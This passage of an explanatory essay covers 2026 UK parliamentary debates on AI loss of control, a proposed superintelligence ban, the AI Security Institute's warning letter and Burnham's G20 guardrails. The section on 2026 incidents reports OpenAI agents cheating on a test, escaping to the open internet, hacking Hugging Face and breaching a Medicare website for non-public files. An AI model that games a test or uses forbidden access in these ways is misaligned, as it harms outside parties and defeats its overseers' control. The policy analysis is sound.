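Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, was more worried about passive loss of control. She said AI would escape control because people had built systems in which nobody was responsible and nobody could intervene in time. Her example was a £240 million Ministry of Defence contract with the American company Palantir for help with operational decisions. This danger should concern even people who think superintelligence is impossible. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, but she too feared relying on AI for things like flood warnings, which would fail in a power cut.

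Lord Leong, replying for the government, said McCallum's warning was about responsibility, not panic. He acknowledged that some experts expected AGI by 2030. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether regulating at the point of use gave developers of general AI a "free pass", Leong said ministers were still working out at which level to regulate. He neither accepted nor rejected Fairfax's three demands.

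On 26 January a minister told peers that both the definition of superintelligence and its feasibility were in dispute (Westminster Brief). In February the government said some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security (Westminster Brief). The two answers are consistent, but if some experts thought such AI might be only four years away, the lack of an agreed definition was a reason to start work on one.

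Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, proposed an international moratorium on 29 January. Ten peers, including Hunt, spoke before the minister replied, and five of them wanted a moratorium or a prohibition (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Hunt cited the nuclear arms treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents. He argued that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its military systems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said the week before that he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined.

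Clement-Jones supported Hunt. The committee he chaired in 2018 had set superintelligence aside, but he now backed an international call to prohibit its development until there was strong public support and scientific agreement on safety. He said that regulating sector by sector could not work for something "more intelligent than the regulator".

The other five had different reasons for doubt. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called one highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Patel preferred to work with countries that had already begun to regulate, such as South Korea. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, from Labour, did not want the government to suppress research. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop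 superintelligence first.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, said the Institute was tracking abilities that could help AI evade control. She did not mention a moratorium. She ended by saying that Britain would be safest if it led in developing and using AI. Leading would help Britain against a hostile state with better AI, but would not protect it from a system that its developers could not control.

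### ControlAI and its supporters

Fairfax, Hunt and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, who spoke in both Lords debates, thanked the non-profit ControlAI for its support. Clement-Jones told peers that its proposals included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a licensing system for advanced AI, and proof of safety before deployment. According to the House of Lords Library, over 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI at the start of 2026. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, himself a supporter, said there were more than 125 by that summer.

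The signatures are weaker evidence of support for a ban than they may appear. Sobel described the supporters as people who recognised superintelligence as a security threat and wanted binding rules for the most powerful AI. Someone could hold both views without wanting a ban, and Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules. A politician also gives up very little by signing. Even if all 125 supporters sat at Westminster, they would make up fewer than one in ten MPs and peers.

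The campaigners' help may also explain why the speeches relied on much the same evidence. Mohamed, Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith all quoted the 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives on the risk of extinction, although a different group, PauseAI, had helped Mohamed. Repeating the statement adds no evidence for it, though it is no less credible because a campaign group circulated it.

### The incidents of 2026

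The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began when OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat on a test. By Sobel's account, they reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face for information that would help them. In September, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had also hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance plan, in June. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reported that the agent had obtained non-public files.

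The attack on Hugging Face was a limited case of active loss of control. It was not misuse in the usual sense, because the agents were using forbidden means to complete a task that people had set them. It was limited in that Sobel describes agents that cheated, not agents that resisted being switched off. But in December 2025, seven months before this attack on a real company, the Institute had reported signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no spontaneous harmful behaviour (Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*).

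The government kept to its existing policy. On 9 September Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them. The Cabinet Office said Britain would continue to test the most advanced models and base its decisions on evidence, and that no country could deal with the risks alone (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). But testing models before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

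That same day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to such warnings by calling for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, but said he did not want a ban on innovation.

### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

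On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in a ten-minute speech. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Sobel also wanted the government to pursue an international agreement.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories came from several parties (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's longer list, because the letter endorsed a particular bill.

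The government said the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading was due on Friday 13 November. Sobel admitted that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but hoped it would make ministers confront the danger.

### The argument for a ban

Sobel and his allies argued roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and it may come soon.
2. If they build it with anything like today's methods, nobody will be able to control it.
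3. A superintelligence that nobody controlled could destroy humanity.
4. A British ban, followed by a treaty, would make this less likely.
5. Therefore Britain should ban superintelligence and seek a treaty.

The first premise is only that superintelligence *may* come soon, so disagreement among experts is not enough to refute it. In January Tarassenko described a Google DeepMind scale on which level 1 matches an unskilled person and level 5 outperforms everyone. He put general AI at level 1 and said the next generation of models would probably reach level 2. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, while Hinton thinks superintelligence is much closer. A government that cannot tell who is right has reason to prepare for both possibilities.

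Sobel is more certain of the second premise than the evidence allows. Nobody has shown whether people could control a superintelligence. The companies concede part of his case. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick quoted OpenAI's statement that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them robustly. Under that statement, a company could still build such a system and test it before deployment. Sobel thinks building it is already too dangerous, and the attack on Hugging Face supports him because those agents escaped from a test.

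The third premise depends partly on whether the system could access things like weapons or financial systems. People could keep AI away from those, but a system better at hacking than any human might get in anyway.

Most objections in Parliament were to the fourth premise. A ban needs a definition of superintelligence, and Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, told peers that even AGI had no agreed definition. A September 2026 US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has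 the banned traits.

Read literally, the first half of the American definition could cover AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person. Lawmakers could avoid this by banning only systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, but then the ban might apply too late. Suppose a company trains a model that beats every expert at 80 kinds of work out of 100. The model is legal, so the company continues, and the next version beats them at 99. The company has now broken the law, but the system that Parliament wanted to prevent already exists.

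A workable ban would therefore need an earlier limit that inspectors could measure, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Hunt and Baroness Harding admired the rule from Baroness Warnock's inquiry that forbids research on human embryos after 14 days. The number of days is debatable, but they are easy to count. Nobody has yet proposed an equally simple limit for AI that would reliably separate safe models from dangerous ones.

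Enforcement is the next difficulty. Markham thought superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Goldsmith was more hopeful because the most advanced systems need chips that only a few machines can make, and companies install those chips in enormous data centres. Goldsmith's argument seems stronger at present. But if algorithms kept improving at the rate that officials estimated in 2023, a model that needs a huge data centre today would need about a thirtieth of the computing power in five years. Inspections might therefore delay superintelligence for years but not prevent it permanently. Even a few years would be valuable if researchers used them to find better methods of control.

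Britain's influence is also limited, and a British ban would reach no further abroad than the regulator the business committee proposed. Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium applies to a British ban that took effect before other countries agreed, though not to the treaty Hunt wanted. With such a ban, Britain would give up some research and investment for a small gain in safety.

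The case for a treaty is therefore stronger than the case for a British ban alone. Sobel could reply that Britain will struggle to persuade other countries to accept a rule it has not adopted. That is a fair point about diplomacy, but it means the bill would serve mainly as a signal to those countries.

### The Institute's letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the Institute's directors, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the Institute published their letter the next day. They told him that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. But that prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

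Their main conclusion was that, if the current course continued, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm. They again said they were highly uncertain, and they did not predict that people would lose control.

They were more definite about the methods for making AI safe, which they said had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This claim concerns existing research, which the Institute is well placed to judge, and does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Ministers had thought loss of control very unlikely when they founded the Institute, but its directors now considered it serious enough to raise with the prime minister.

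The directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by *Politico*. In January ministers had promised to remain vigilant, but watching for evidence before acting helps only if the evidence comes early enough to act on.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees, including the directors' statement that they were highly uncertain. But he also said the world was at a "tipping point", which sounds more definite than anything he read out.

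He had just dealt with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that had forced services offline. He told MPs that its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, and that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined (LBC). Investigators did not yet know who was responsible. An AI-assisted attack by criminals or a hostile state would be misuse, not evidence that AI is escaping control, but the incident made the subject harder for a prime minister to postpone.

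Burnham proposed that the G20 countries agree on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Only the first guardrail deals directly with loss of control, and it describes a result without explaining how to achieve it. Burnham's core principle was that people must always keep control of AI, but his advisers had just told him that existing methods might not ensure this for much more capable systems. Taken strictly, the principle means that nobody should build such systems until better methods exist. This is close to what Sobel wanted, but Burnham did not draw that conclusion.

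Burnham hoped to secure the agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Institute was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami (IBTimes UK). Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the Manchester summit, so he wanted international work to begin at once and offered other countries the Institute's help in testing models.

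The G20 has one clear advantage over a coalition of willing countries, which is that the United States and China both belong to it. Burnham had explained the G20's method in a speech on 22 September, reported in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). After the 2008 financial crisis, small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect. But this method depends on what governments do at home, and Burnham had not committed to a British AI law.

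At home he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He admitted that he had needed persuading to give Narayan a Cabinet seat and was now "extremely relieved" that he had done so. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Much of this is protection against attackers, which would help if a rogue system broke into a network but would not keep a developer in control of its own model.

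Smout and Piper reported in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that Burnham accepted the existing approach might not always be sufficient. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, thought Burnham should go further. Harvey doubted that the laboratories would ever voluntarily show outsiders how their models worked, and wanted Britain to make transparency a condition of operating there.

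Other commentators also discussed Burnham's motives and timing, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes several of them. The *Financial Times* noted that AI had seemed largely peripheral to him when he took office in July. Andrew McDonald of *Politico* wrote that Downing Street felt it had to show it had a grip on the issue. Robert Booth of *The Guardian* was more hopeful, and thought Burnham might shape the world's response by brokering between the powers, as Harold Macmillan had between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

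Tom Ough of *UnHerd* thought Burnham's delay reflected poorly on him. He also thought Britain could gain influence by building many more data centres and developing open-weight models. This might strengthen Burnham's position at the G20, but open-weight models can't be withdrawn once released, which would fit badly with his first guardrail.
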